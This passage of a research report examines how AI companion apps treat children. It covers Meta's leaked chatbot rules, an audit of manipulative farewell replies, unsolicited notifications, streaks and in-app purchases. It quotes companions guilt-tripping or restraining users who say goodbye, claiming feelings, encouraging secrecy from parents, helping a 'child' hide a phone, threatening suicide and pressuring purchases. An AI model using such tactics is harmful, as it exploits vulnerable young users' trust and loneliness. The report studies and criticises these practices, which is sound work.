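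Neither benchmark tested a dedicated companion app, and both scored single replies, although intimacy builds over weeks. Newer benchmarks fill some of these gaps. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests how models reinforce parasocial behaviour over several turns. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) scores ten models separately in conversations with teenagers and with adults, on criteria that include claiming feelings about the user, using pet names, asking for secrets and encouraging secrecy from parents. *CompanionBench* (2026) is meant to distinguish warmth from real support, such as handling a crisis well. Warmth and support diverged across 28 chatbots, and models built for role-play ranked near the bottom despite being the most immersive.

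### Meta's rules on romantic talk with minors

Outsiders rarely see what a company has decided to let its chatbots do. In August 2025, Horwitz revealed "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. The rules allowed chatbots "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". One example allowed a chatbot to praise a shirtless eight-year-old's body in adoring terms. The rules did forbid describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

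The document stated that its examples were not necessarily ideal replies, so it set limits on what the chatbots could say and did not instruct them to flirt. Allowing romance with a child was still a design decision. Two people told Reuters that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had complained to managers that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman said the passages were erroneous and contradicted company policy, and admitted that the company had enforced that policy inconsistently.

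The company then tightened its rules in stages:

- Later in August 2025, as The Decoder (2025) reports, Meta began training its chatbots not to discuss romance, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers, and closed characters such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl" to them.
- Revised guidelines for contractors, which Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* describes, barred romantic role-play if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one.
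- In October 2025, Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, promised that parents would be able to block characters and see which topics their teens discuss with them.
- On 23 January 2026, Meta announced a global pause on teens' access to AI characters while it built a new version. Fortune (2026) noted that a trial over child safety on its platforms was due to begin in New Mexico within days, and that the new characters would stick to topics such as sports and education.

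Meta has since continued to build products for young users. In October 2026, it extended parental supervision to its Meta AI app, according to MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026). That month it also launched Waddle World, an app in which children raise a virtual pet. Hutchinson (2026) compares it to a Tamagotchi in *Meta launches two new AI apps, including one aimed at kids*.

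These changes deal mainly with roles and topics. Horwitz had also found that the standards did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people, and Mosseri and Wang don't mention this. Teenagers could also still use Meta's general assistant after the January pause. That is probably the safer product, but DarkBench and INTIMA both found general models that encouraged friendship without being given a character to play.

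### What children may gain from warmth and role-play

Supporters of companions respond that a shy child can practise an awkward conversation with a character that won't laugh, and that a child with no one to confide in can confide in the character. *What Parents Can See* (2026) cites a study in which people aged 16 to 21 valued a mental health chatbot for its anonymity, constant availability and lack of judgment. Kran and colleagues class human-likeness as a dark pattern when companies misuse it, but they also cite research in which human-like chatbots encouraged people to open up, reduced loneliness and eased suicidal thoughts. Most of this evidence comes from young adults or from chatbots built for therapy, so it supports the case for children's companions only indirectly.

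A colder assistant has drawbacks too. In INTIMA, a user described struggling with anxiety and depression and called the conversations a life-saver. Phi-4 recommended a mental health professional, while Claude told the user that it was "completely okay to not be okay right now". INTIMA's scoring favours Phi-4's boundary, but a 14-year-old who has just admitted to these struggles for the first time might take a referral as a rejection and stop talking. A better reply would probably offer warmth first and then the referral.

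A companion's unlimited patience can both help and harm neurodivergent children. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of research on AI safety for young people, raises the concern that autistic adolescents might come to expect the same patience from people. That patience is presumably also why some of them find a companion easier to talk to. The review adds that simply taking the companion away leaves the need for connection unmet.

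### Which parts a company could remove

Some parts of the personality could be removed with almost no harm to these uses. A child can rehearse a difficult conversation without believing that the other speaker is human, and can feel less judged without hearing that only Mia understands her. Sincere claims to be human, claims to have missed her, requests for secrets and encouragement to hide things from parents all rely on the child being lonely or misunderstanding the companion, so they count as manipulation under the test set out earlier. Constant agreement could be removed too, which should improve the rehearsal, since real friends disagree and a child has to learn how to make up afterwards.

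Ruling out romantic roles for minors is nearly as easy a decision. A 17-year-old who wants to write a love story does lose something, but a chatbot can help write one without playing the boyfriend.

Memory is harder to limit, because continuity is much of why children return to a story or a supportive conversation. A company could save the plot, the names and the date of the maths exam, let the child see and delete these notes, and stop the companion from bringing up old confidences unprompted. Voice helps children who have difficulty reading or typing, and a company can offer it without a flirtatious avatar. It can also keep a persona that is plainly a character. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* describes proposals for limited backstories, natural stopping points and encouragement to reconnect with people offline, but finds that nobody has tested them long enough to know whether they reduce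 attachment or dependence.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examined companion transcripts and found signs of emotional overreliance in 72. Distress when the AI broke its role appeared 42 times, all in eight of those transcripts. If a company later makes Mia more honest, most users may barely notice, but a few would feel that they had lost someone. That is a good reason to leave these parts out before a child gets to know her.

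## Messages that discourage leaving and prompt return

Mia's line about waiting all day is invented, but popular companion apps often send messages like it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, measured how often apps try to keep users from leaving after they say goodbye, then tested on adults whether the attempts work.

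Researchers studied goodbyes because they are the clearest sign that a user wants to stop. In three collections of chatbot conversations, between 11% and 23% contained a farewell such as "gtg" or "talk to you later", and more than half of very long conversations did. An app can therefore recognise from users' own words when they are about to leave, and its most engaged users give that signal most often.

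### The audit of 1,200 farewells

The team held 200 conversations on each of six apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. In each conversation, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two authors read each reply and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. The table's example for the last tactic is invented, and the others come from the paper.

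| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit: the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect: leaving hurts the companion | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond: the user owes an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% |
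| Fear of missing out: something good is coming | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Restraint: the user may not go | The character grabs the user's arm and says, "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The user says good night and the companion asks about her favourite film. | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

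PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never did. The paper's headline rate of 37% is the average for the other five apps. Including Flourish's 200 farewells would lower it to 31%.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of risks and remedies, concludes from Flourish's record that such manipulation is a design choice and not an unavoidable part of companionship. Flourish does show that a companion can do without these tactics. But it is also a public benefit corporation, sold no premium add-ons at the time, and offers a single supportive persona where most of the others offer thousands of characters, so its record can't show which of these differences mattered.

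Chai's low rate is surprising because its engineers had published their methods for lengthening conversations. De Freitas and colleagues tested Chai through a programming interface, which may behave differently from the app, but the result suggests that a company's training goals may not predict how its product responds when a user says goodbye. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they picked popular characters at random, so some of the clinginess may come from whoever wrote the character. They don't know whether training, company instructions or something else produced the messages. The audit took place before late May 2025, and the apps may have changed since.

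### What the messages did to adults

The experiments involved 3,300 US adults, according to the abstract. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4 that they knew to be an AI. When they said goodbye, Jessie replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies from the audit, chosen at random. The team did not test another tactic from the audit, ignoring the goodbye. Participants could then end the chat with a button or stay for up to ten more minutes.

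In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of the same manipulative replies or a neutral one. On 100-point scales, they rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app and to speak badly of it. The table combines the two experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Wish to stop using the app | Bad word of mouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
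| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 | 35 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 43 | 36 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.46 | 60 | 52 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 0.98 | 48 | 39 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 70 | 62 |

All five tactics increased the time people stayed and the number of messages and words they sent. The abstract's figure of "up to 14×" comes from the fear-of-missing-out hook, which raised the average from 0.23 to 3.60 messages, an increase of more than 14 times the baseline. The baseline is small because at least three-quarters of the people who got a plain goodbye sent nothing more. The hook kept people in the chat about 80 seconds longer, which isn't much for one evening. The experiment can't show whether the hook would still work the tenth time someone saw it.

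To find out why people stayed, the team asked them how they had felt just after Jessie's reply. Curiosity accounted for much of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out hook. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time, which fits people sending a quick protest. Enjoyment explained none of the effect. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because the team randomized the replies but not the feelings.

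Another experiment, with 1,160 people, supports the claim about curiosity. The hook raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while expected enjoyment stayed at about 57. It worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't require an established relationship.

Guilt didn't explain the results either, but these people had talked to Jessie for only 15 minutes. A girl who has talked to Mia every evening for a month may feel differently.

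The team read 250 transcripts in which the participant had written back after a manipulative reply. About 43% of these participants answered politely, and 75% repeated that they were leaving. After Jessie described grabbing one participant by the arm, that person offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Being paid to take part in a study may have made participants more patient than they would be at home.

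### What the tactics cost the company

Restraint and emotional neglect made people much more likely to say they would leave the app and warn others. People also rated the company's liability for those two tactics at about 76 out of 100, compared with 58 after a neutral reply. A firm that looked ahead would presumably drop both tactics, but the fear-of-missing-out hook, which kept people longest, did not significantly increase any of these responses.

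De Freitas told Karpas in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026) that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. His own data suggest they are somewhat better at it, since readers rated the hook as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, though they didn't hold it against the company. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a newer summary of the study, adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation when they perceive a manipulative intent. The hook therefore seems to depend partly on the user not understanding it, which bears on the first condition of the test set out earlier.

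A company can also easily miss these downsides, because a user who has had enough may leave weeks after a short A/B test has ended. The study's evidence for them is what people said about an imaginary app, not actual cancellations.

### What can be inferred for children

The participants' average age was over 40, and De Freitas and colleagues leave adolescents to future research. But many companion apps barely check ages, so children who use the audited apps probably receive these messages too, unless the company treats their accounts differently.

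The experiments are weaker evidence about children. Children are curious and polite too, so the tactics probably work on them, but the 14-fold rise doesn't measure how well. Children's weaker self-control is one reason to expect a stronger effect, and their beliefs about AI are another. *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, a 2026 opinion article in JAMA Pediatrics by Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker, cites a study of 6- to 10-year-olds in which 46% believed that an AI assistant can think and 65% that it can be a friend. A child who believes that has more reason than the adults in the experiments to worry about hurting it. But a 15-year-old who is used to closing chat windows may find it easier than a 45-year-old to leave without saying anything. Only an experiment with young people would settle this, and none seems to exist.

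*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), from the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, is the closest thing to an audit of products for young children. Its adult researchers said they had to go while talking to three AI toys: the Miko 3 robot, the Kumma teddy bear and Curio's Grok, a toy rocket unrelated to xAI's chatbot.

The toys responded differently when a user tried to leave. Grok sometimes signed off with "Catch you later, space explorer", and at other times proposed doing "something fun together instead". Miko discouraged leaving most strongly. Asked "Can I go now?", it showed a scared face, covered it with its hands and shook its body from side to side. When a researcher said that she wanted to play with her friends, Miko started a nursery-rhyme video. Murray and colleagues say it is unclear whether the company meant this to draw children back in. A robot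 that misheard the sentence might do the same. They give examples but do not report how often these responses occurred. Companies market such toys for ages 3 to 12.

ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) tested Character.AI with accounts registered to children. Adult researchers posed as five children aged 12 to 15 and talked to 50 characters for about 50 hours. They logged 173 replies as "emotional manipulation and addiction", roughly one every 17 minutes. The count comes from an advocacy group, the researchers sometimes raised sensitive topics on purpose, and the category includes claims to be human as well as demands for more time. It can't be compared with the 26.5% in the farewell audit, but it does show that the behaviour still occurred on accounts registered to minors.

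In one conversation, a "14-year-old" named Amir told a character based on the superhero Gwen Stacy that school and his parents kept them apart. The character first made sensible suggestions, such as negotiating with his parents. When he proposed sneaking his phone into school, it called this a great idea and told him where to hide the phone.

Two studies from 2026 found similar behaviour in other settings. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with a companion, and collected chat excerpts from most of them. Companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The study shows that companions can behave this way, but it can't show how often they do, because it had only 16 participants and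 many of them had answered an advertisement on social media.

*Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, draws on those interviews, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and test conversations with Character.AI. In one exchange similar to the bedtime case, the user wrote, "my curfew is 9", and worried about getting into trouble. The romantic companion answered that a few more minutes wouldn't hurt.

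They also found a milder pattern in general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which tend to praise the question, answer it and then offer to do something else. In testimony to the US Senate, Torney (2025) of Common Sense Media argued that constant validation and follow-up questions work particularly well on teenagers. This is plausible but unproven, and a follow-up question is often useful and can be ignored without seeming to abandon anyone. Still, far more children use these assistants than use companion apps, and they get no natural stopping point when every reply ends with an offer.

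### Notifications and messages the user didn't ask for

A message that discourages a user from leaving works only while the app is open. To bring back a user who has left, the company has to reach them outside the app, for example by email or with a push notification on the lock screen. Any app can send "You have unread messages", but a companion app can also put the character's name on the notification and have the model write it based on the persona and the recent conversation. A child then sees a message from the character among texts from people she knows.

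The tests of Character.AI documented such messages on children's accounts:

- After a brief classroom scene, a 34-year-old art teacher character sent a push notification to "Olivia", aged 12, offering a one-on-one lesson. When she later stopped talking to him, several emails urged her to return.
- When Amir left a conversation with an adult character called Briar, notifications told him that she was growing impatient.
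- Gwen Stacy invited him to join her for an activity that weekend.

ParentsTogether Action reports that many characters sent such messages whenever the researchers took a break. Families have also described receiving them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that a mother searched her daughter's phone after the girl began having panic attacks and found several emails from Character.AI. According to Futurism's *Just Awful*, the parents of Juliana Peralta, who died by suicide at 13, told CBS News that her phone was still receiving the app's notifications two years later. Whatever role the app played in her death, it evidently has no limit on how long it keeps messaging an inactive user.

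Character.AI may not be unusual. When a presenter for the California broadcaster KQED stopped answering a chatbot playing a character called Jacob Black, it messaged her several times to restart the conversation.

Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported in October that the company would cut young people off from its characters. That removes the chat these notifications led to, at least for users the company recognises as under 18. PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates in the farewell audit but have drawn much less attention.

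Some notifications are harmless, such as a five o'clock reminder that a child has asked a study companion to send. A message saying that Briar is impatient describes a feeling nobody has, and it arrives when the child has decided to do something else. It therefore fails the test for manipulation more clearly than most lines inside a story. A later section covers how UK law treats such nudges.

### Streaks and unpredictable rewards

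A streak counts how many days in a row someone has used an app and resets to zero after a missed day. The pressure to keep it grows with its length, so a child with little to lose on day three may, by day ninety, open the app while ill or on holiday just to protect the streak. People generally dislike losing something more than they like gaining it, and taking a day off means losing the streak.

Miko uses a milder version of the streak. Murray and colleagues found that it gives a "Daily Bonus" of gems each day a child plays with it. The child can trade gems for stickers and scroll through greyed-out stickers that are still locked. As they describe it, a child who misses a day loses that day's gems but keeps the rest. Neither of the other two toys had a reward system. Among apps, *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) found that game-like features were prevalent in the interfaces of five widely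 used companions. There is less evidence about how these features affect children's use of companions, as distinct from other apps.

Psychologists have known since B. F. Skinner's animal experiments that rewards arriving after a varying number of attempts can keep behaviour going long after the rewards stop. Slot machines use this principle. AI companions have some of this unpredictability built in, because a language model can answer the same message in many ways. Most replies are ordinary and a few are funny or touching, and on apps with a button for a different reply, each press gives the user another chance at a better one. A company could add to the effect by having the companion send surprise selfies or make sudden confessions. There is no public documentation of whether any company deliberately tunes the timing of such rewards, so this remains a possibility to investigate.

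### Designs that let users go

The simplest alternative is a plain goodbye, which can still be warm and needs no new technology. In the farewell experiment, Jessie's neutral reply wished people a calm and peaceful day, and nearly all of them left.

Researchers disagree about when a warm farewell becomes coaxing. Hiniker and colleagues list "just come back whenever you can, I'll be here" as an example of coaxing, and Murray and colleagues note that all three toys sometimes said something similar. The line seems acceptable for an older child if the companion says it only once, because it accepts the goodbye and asks for nothing. But when a researcher asked Miko how it would feel, the robot replied, "I would feel very sad if you went away", which makes the child responsible for the robot's mood.

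A natural stopping point is where an activity finishes, like the end of a chapter. A story companion could close the scene after twenty minutes and save the next one for tomorrow, and a homework helper could stop once the problem is solved. ParentsTogether Action found no such stopping points on Character.AI, where the characters answered every message. The adult researchers all said they felt some compulsion to continue longer than they intended.

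Leaving a companion permanently should also be easy. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* proposes "ease of exit" as a design principle, which would let users pause, reset or end the relationship and delete what the companion remembers. Unlike a polite good night, this addresses the break-ups that Chen and Hiniker's participants struggled with.

Break reminders are the option companies mention most readily. According to Axios' *AI companions* (2025), OpenAI lists "nudging for breaks during long sessions" among its safeguards for minors. Its statement gives no figure for how many users stop after a reminder, and it seems that no published trial has tested whether the reminders work for children who use companions.

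The farewell study gives some reason to expect only modest benefits from reminders. A reminder helps a user who has lost track of time decide to leave, but three-quarters of the people who wrote back to Jessie had already decided and said so again. If the girl sees a reminder at half past ten, tells Mia she is going and gets the line about waiting all day, the reminder has only led her to another message that pressures her to stay. A reminder in Mia's own voice could be worse, since it might become one more emotional goodbye. A plain notice from the app, followed by a neutral farewell and no notifications until morning, would probably work better. Some laws go further and require breaks, as a later section explains.

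Many bills rely on a separate measure, reminders that the companion is an AI. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Karpas that very few users are unaware of this, and that knowing it doesn't change how their brains respond. The people who were so courteous to Jessie knew from the start that she was an AI.

A company could use an A/B test to find out whether break reminders work. One group of children would see no reminder, a second would see a plain reminder, and a third would see the same reminder and have a companion that doesn't discourage them from leaving. The company would then compare how soon children in each group stopped and whether they reopened the app that night.

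## How companion apps earn money from children's attention and data

When a girl stays up another twenty minutes chatting with an AI companion, the company earns money from that time only if it sells her something, shows her an advertisement or finds a use for what she types.

| What the child does | How the company earns from it |
|---|---|
| Subscribes, perhaps on a parent's card | A monthly or yearly fee for more messages, better memory or extra features |
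| Uses up the free messages or picks a better model | Credits, which the app sells in packs and deducts as she chats |
| Buys the companion a gift or an outfit | The price of an item that costs almost nothing to supply |
| Taps a locked photo, voice note or romantic mode | A one-off payment in credits, or a new subscription |
| Watches an advertisement | A payment from the advertiser |
| Tells the companion about her day | Training data for a better product, or a profile that helps advertisers reach her |

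Companies don't benefit equally from long conversations under subscriptions, credits and advertising. Every reply uses computing power, so a flat-fee subscriber who chats until midnight costs the company more than one who stops at nine, and the company gains mainly if she renews. Credits can bring in money with each extra message, and advertising brings in money with each extra view.

Companies can also charge a subscription for access to a particular personality. Claypool reports that after users protested against the loss of GPT-4o, OpenAI restored it for paying users. xAI released its animated Grok companions, including a sexualised anime girl, to paying subscribers.

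### What an audit of five apps found

The most detailed evidence on how companion apps sell comes from *Playing Games with My Heart*, published in May 2026 by Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, most of them at Trinity College Dublin. They listed more than 130 apps, using an earlier survey and searches of the Irish and UK Google Play stores in November 2025. From the apps that simulate friendship or romance and let users customise a character, they chose the five with the most users: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. These five are therefore the most popular only within that group, and they don't include Character.AI, Talkie or PolyBuzz.

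One researcher followed a script through each app in three rounds. The first covered signing up, and the second covered the free features, including shops and minigames. In the third, the researcher bought in-app currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and then cancelled. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 and 25 hours to see what it sent. The whole team annotated recordings of the first round. Two people annotated each app independently for the other two rounds and then compared notes.

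The count of dark patterns included every case where an interface manipulated information or choices in ways that benefited the designer at the expense of the user's welfare, whether or not the designer intended it. Erotic content was counted separately.

| App | Information | Choices | Other dark patterns | All dark patterns | Erotic or objectifying content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 | 0 |
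| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 | 24 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 | 2 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 | 4 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 | 2 |
| All five | 87 | 100 | 89 | 276 | 32 |

The information patterns consisted of 28 cases of missing information, 26 of unclear consequences, 18 of misleading wording, 8 of delayed information and 7 of false statements. More than half of the choice patterns (53) presented options unequally, often with a large "subscribe" button and a small X for declining. Another 19 left out a reasonable option, 18 distracted the user from a choice and 10 restricted what the user could do.

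An app with more screens gives annotators more to find, and a misleading label counts as much as a hidden price, so these totals don't rank the apps by harm. The annotators also disagreed about 11 of the 89 "other" patterns, including whether a character's thanks after a purchase was a dark pattern. In Google Play reviews, the team found complaints about crashes and poor performance more easily than complaints about dark patterns. This may be because users don't notice deceptive design, but the team also searched for academic phrases that few reviewers would use.

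Many of the patterns concerned money. All five apps let users start using a feature before revealing that it required payment. All five also sold an in-app currency, which obscures the real price and comes in fixed amounts that leave unusable change. Replika had two currencies, and users could buy one only with the other. Some apps defaulted to a paid chat model even when a free one was available. Linky, Replika, Paradot and HiWaifu gave no clear information or options for unsubscribing inside the app. HiWaifu showed an unskippable full-screen video ad every time users opened a chat.

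Linky, Paradot and Replika also had levels for the user's relationship with the character. Paradot users earned "relationship points", and higher levels in the three apps unlocked features such as more "intimacy" with the character. All three apps gave users currency for their first visit each day. Linky put this reward on its subscription screen, so users saw the prices whenever they collected it. Linky also had slot-machine-style minigames and a "gacha" game, in which users spent currency on random cards of varying rarity.

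Users who spend nothing can still be useful to these companies. Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot rewarded users with in-app currency for creating characters, especially popular ones, and two of the three also rewarded them for inviting friends. A child could supply an app with characters and new customers in return for currency that cost the company almost nothing.

Linky accounted for three-quarters of the erotic or objectifying content. It sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and users had to go through at least four settings on two screens to turn them off. Linky and HiWaifu showed sexualised content on their opening screens, whether or not users had looked for it.

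The audit didn't examine how apps check a user's age, and it didn't compare children's accounts with adults'. It therefore can't show whether a 13-year-old would see the same shop, card game or erotic characters. Firmino found that most companion apps barely check ages, which suggests that many children would see them by entering an adult's birth date.

### When the friend is the seller

A companion app's paywall can separate a girl from a character she considers a friend, and that character can be the one asking her for money. Refusing may then feel like a comment on the friendship. She also can't switch to a competitor, because no other app offers the same character. By comparison, a reader who declines to pay for a newspaper loses an article and doesn't seem to hurt anyone.

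Rauh and colleagues saw several apps involve the companion in purchases and cancellations. Replika showed the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens, and the companion expressed pleasure when the user bought things for it. Paradot announced that it was creating memories, then showed an upgrade pitch when the user tapped to see them. When the researchers told the companions that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's answered, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply", and Replika's asked what was making the user want to cancel "our chats". These are single replies, so they don't show how often the companions respond this way.

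This example is invented, but most of its steps resemble features the team found in different apps. The girl has told Mia that Ella ignored her at lunch.

1. At twenty past ten, Mia writes, "I recorded something for you about Ella. I was so nervous making it."
2. The girl taps the voice note. Only then does the app reveal that listening costs 300 gems. Mia's face appears behind a large "Unlock" button and a small X.
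3. The smallest pack is 500 gems for $4.99. She buys it and hears the message.
4. Mia writes, "You did that for me? I'm so happy."
5. The girl has 200 gems left, which isn't enough for another voice note.

At the pack's rate, the voice message costs about $2.99, but she has to buy a $4.99 pack to hear it. A second pack would unlock two more messages. She would then have spent $9.98 on three messages and have 100 gems left, too few to unlock another.

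The offer fails both parts of the earlier test. Nobody was nervous, and the app had no reason to generate the recording before she paid, so the pitch depends on her not understanding how the app works. It also uses her hurt about Ella. The app could instead display a plain notice in its own name: "Voice notes cost $2.99 each. Text replies are free." Some children would still buy one, but there would be little to object to beyond the usual questions about selling to 13-year-olds.

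A company that trained its reward model on purchases could end up with a chatbot that makes such pitches by itself. The methods Chai and Meta have published don't include training on purchases, and it isn't known whether any other companion company does it.

Not every purchase is suspect. A child who buys her companion a coat may enjoy it as she would enjoy dressing a doll, and a subscription can pay for a product without advertising. Friendliness doesn't always help a seller, either. In *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026), participants imagined looking for gift ideas on a website, and small talk from its AI marketing representative backfired commercially. That result may not carry over to companions, because the participants didn't already know the representative, whereas a child has had a month of evenings to come to see Mia as a friend before Mia mentions gems.

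Other businesses have sold access to affection. Chen and Hiniker describe dating platforms that sent teasers such as "someone likes you" to get people to return or subscribe. The US Federal Trade Commission placed Match Group, which used this practice, under a permanent order that restricts deceptive advertising and requires clearer disclosures and simpler cancellation. Chen and Hiniker also cite the UK's description of romance fraud, in which a scammer persuades someone that a relationship is genuine and then makes emotional requests for money. Unlike a scammer, a companion company normally discloses somewhere that the companion is an AI and delivers what the customer paid for, but its request for money can look much the same to a child.

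### From conversations to advertising

Companies can also earn money from what children type. One way is to use the messages in the training loop described earlier, which Claypool argues also makes a product better at getting young people to reveal private information. Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, told the US Senate that she could not see his last messages because the company considered them trade secrets. A later section covers the reported sale of Character.AI's chat records and whether such revenue models conflict structurally with children's interests.

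The audited apps' terms gave users little control over how their data is used. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky and Nomi reserved the right to use data for "any purpose", which the researchers consider a breach of European data protection law. HiWaifu's terms were ambiguous about whether it shares users' messages with third parties.

Advertising connects conversation to income more directly. On 16 December 2025, Meta began using people's interactions with its AI features to choose the posts and advertisements they see, so someone who discusses hiking might later see advertisements for boots. Meta (2025) announced the change in October, when more than a billion people used Meta AI each month. According to iAfrica, Meta combines the chats with data such as likes and follows, and people who use Meta AI can't opt out.

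Naidu (2025) explains in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook's revised policy covers prompts, responses and feedback, as well as what other people tell the AI about a user. So if the girl complained to Meta AI about Ella, she could be giving Meta information about Ella as well as herself.

A critic told Fortune (2025) that the change probably gives Meta another financial reason to keep people chatting. Meta responded that teenagers' accounts use its strictest setting for sensitive content by default, including for AI interactions. That setting limits what teenagers see, but it doesn't settle whether their chats influence which advertisements they get.

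OpenAI more clearly excluded minors when it began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in 2026. AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* reports that the test covered signed-in adults on the free plan and the cheaper paid plan, Go, and initially avoided sensitive topics such as mental health. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* says teenagers do not "currently" see ads on any plan, which leaves room for a change.

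The rule works only if OpenAI knows who is a teenager. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that OpenAI began introducing age prediction in January. The system uses the age a user gives, how old the account is, when and how the person uses it, and the general topics they discuss. If it classifies a 15-year-old as an adult, she can get advertisements. AdExchanger also reports that OpenAI planned to include logged-out users, who have no account history from which to predict an age, in the next round of testing.

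Age checks also create privacy risks. One user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* left a companion platform after it asked for face verification, because they feared hackers and the exposure of personal information. Predicting age from behaviour avoids the face scan, but it means analysing children's conversations to protect them from advertising.

OpenAI says that, by default, ChatGPT doesn't have access to the ads shown to users. This separates the chatbot from the seller, unlike Mia's offer. An advertiser would probably prefer Mia to recommend its lip balm during a conversation about school, which a 13-year-old would find much harder to recognise as advertising.

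*AdTech 3.0* (2026), by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, concludes that language models create no new data protection requirements for advertising but change how companies need to apply the existing ones. People must be able to recognise an advertisement and understand how their prompts, earlier interactions or inferred interests may have affected it.

The ICO also warns that advertising systems may combine conversations with other signals to infer things a person never said and wouldn't expect the system to work out. Some inferences may involve special category data, such as information about health or sexuality, which the law protects more strictly. A companion's logs are likely to contain plenty of material for such inferences. If a girl mentions skipped lunches, bad sleep and dread of Mondays, a system could guess that she is anxious or has an eating problem, though she said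 neither. The report's main findings apply to everyone. A later section covers the Children's Code, which is specific to children.

### How much of the money comes from children

No reliable public figures show how much companion apps earn from minors. Appfigures projected that the 337 companion products it counted would bring in more than $120 million in 2025, an average of about $356,000 each. Claypool reports this projection alongside growth of 500% in a year. The firm's user data exclude under-18s, so they can't show how much of this revenue would come from children.

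Teenagers may be important customers for at least one large seller. Lovey-Dovey, the highest-earning companion app of 2025, has a teen rating in the Google Play store and advertises "exciting romantic chats". However, its maker aims it at women, and Claypool gives no figure for how many of its customers are teenagers.

The companies' own records may not be much better at showing which customers are children. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, notes that they can easily sign up with a false age. A subscription bought by a child who did so will look like an adult's, as will a purchase on a parent's card.

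A companion company's value may also depend on more than its sales to users. In 2024, Google announced a $2.7 billion deal to rehire Character.AI's founders and license its technology. That is more than twenty times the projected 2025 revenue of all the products Appfigures counted. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the users' conversations contributed to the price.

Even less is known about the heaviest users. Claypool cites a Harvard case study on how Replika tried to make money. The study reports internal research showing that heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as trauma, terminal illness, divorce or losing a job. Replika considered becoming a mental health app but decided against it, and its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, spoke of the risks of "catering to people on the edge".

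That research describes how much people used Replika, not how much they spent. If people who use it more also spend more, a large part of the income could come from people in difficulty. The same might be true among teenagers, but no published data show whether either is the case. Companies could settle much of this by reporting revenue by age group and amount of use. The app stores may be able to produce better figures on age, since they process many of the payments and know which accounts parents have set up for their children.

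## What the evidence shows about dependency and harm in children

No one seems to have published a trial that randomly assigned children to use or not use an AI companion for long enough to measure the effects. The large trials enrolled adults, and the evidence on children comes mostly from surveys, teenagers' posts and tests by adults posing as minors. This evidence suggests that companions comfort many young people, at least briefly, and that some form attachments they want to break but can't. It doesn't show how many children are worse off than they would have been without a companion.

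| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | Whether a design or an amount of use causes an effect | Covers only the people, products and weeks it tested |
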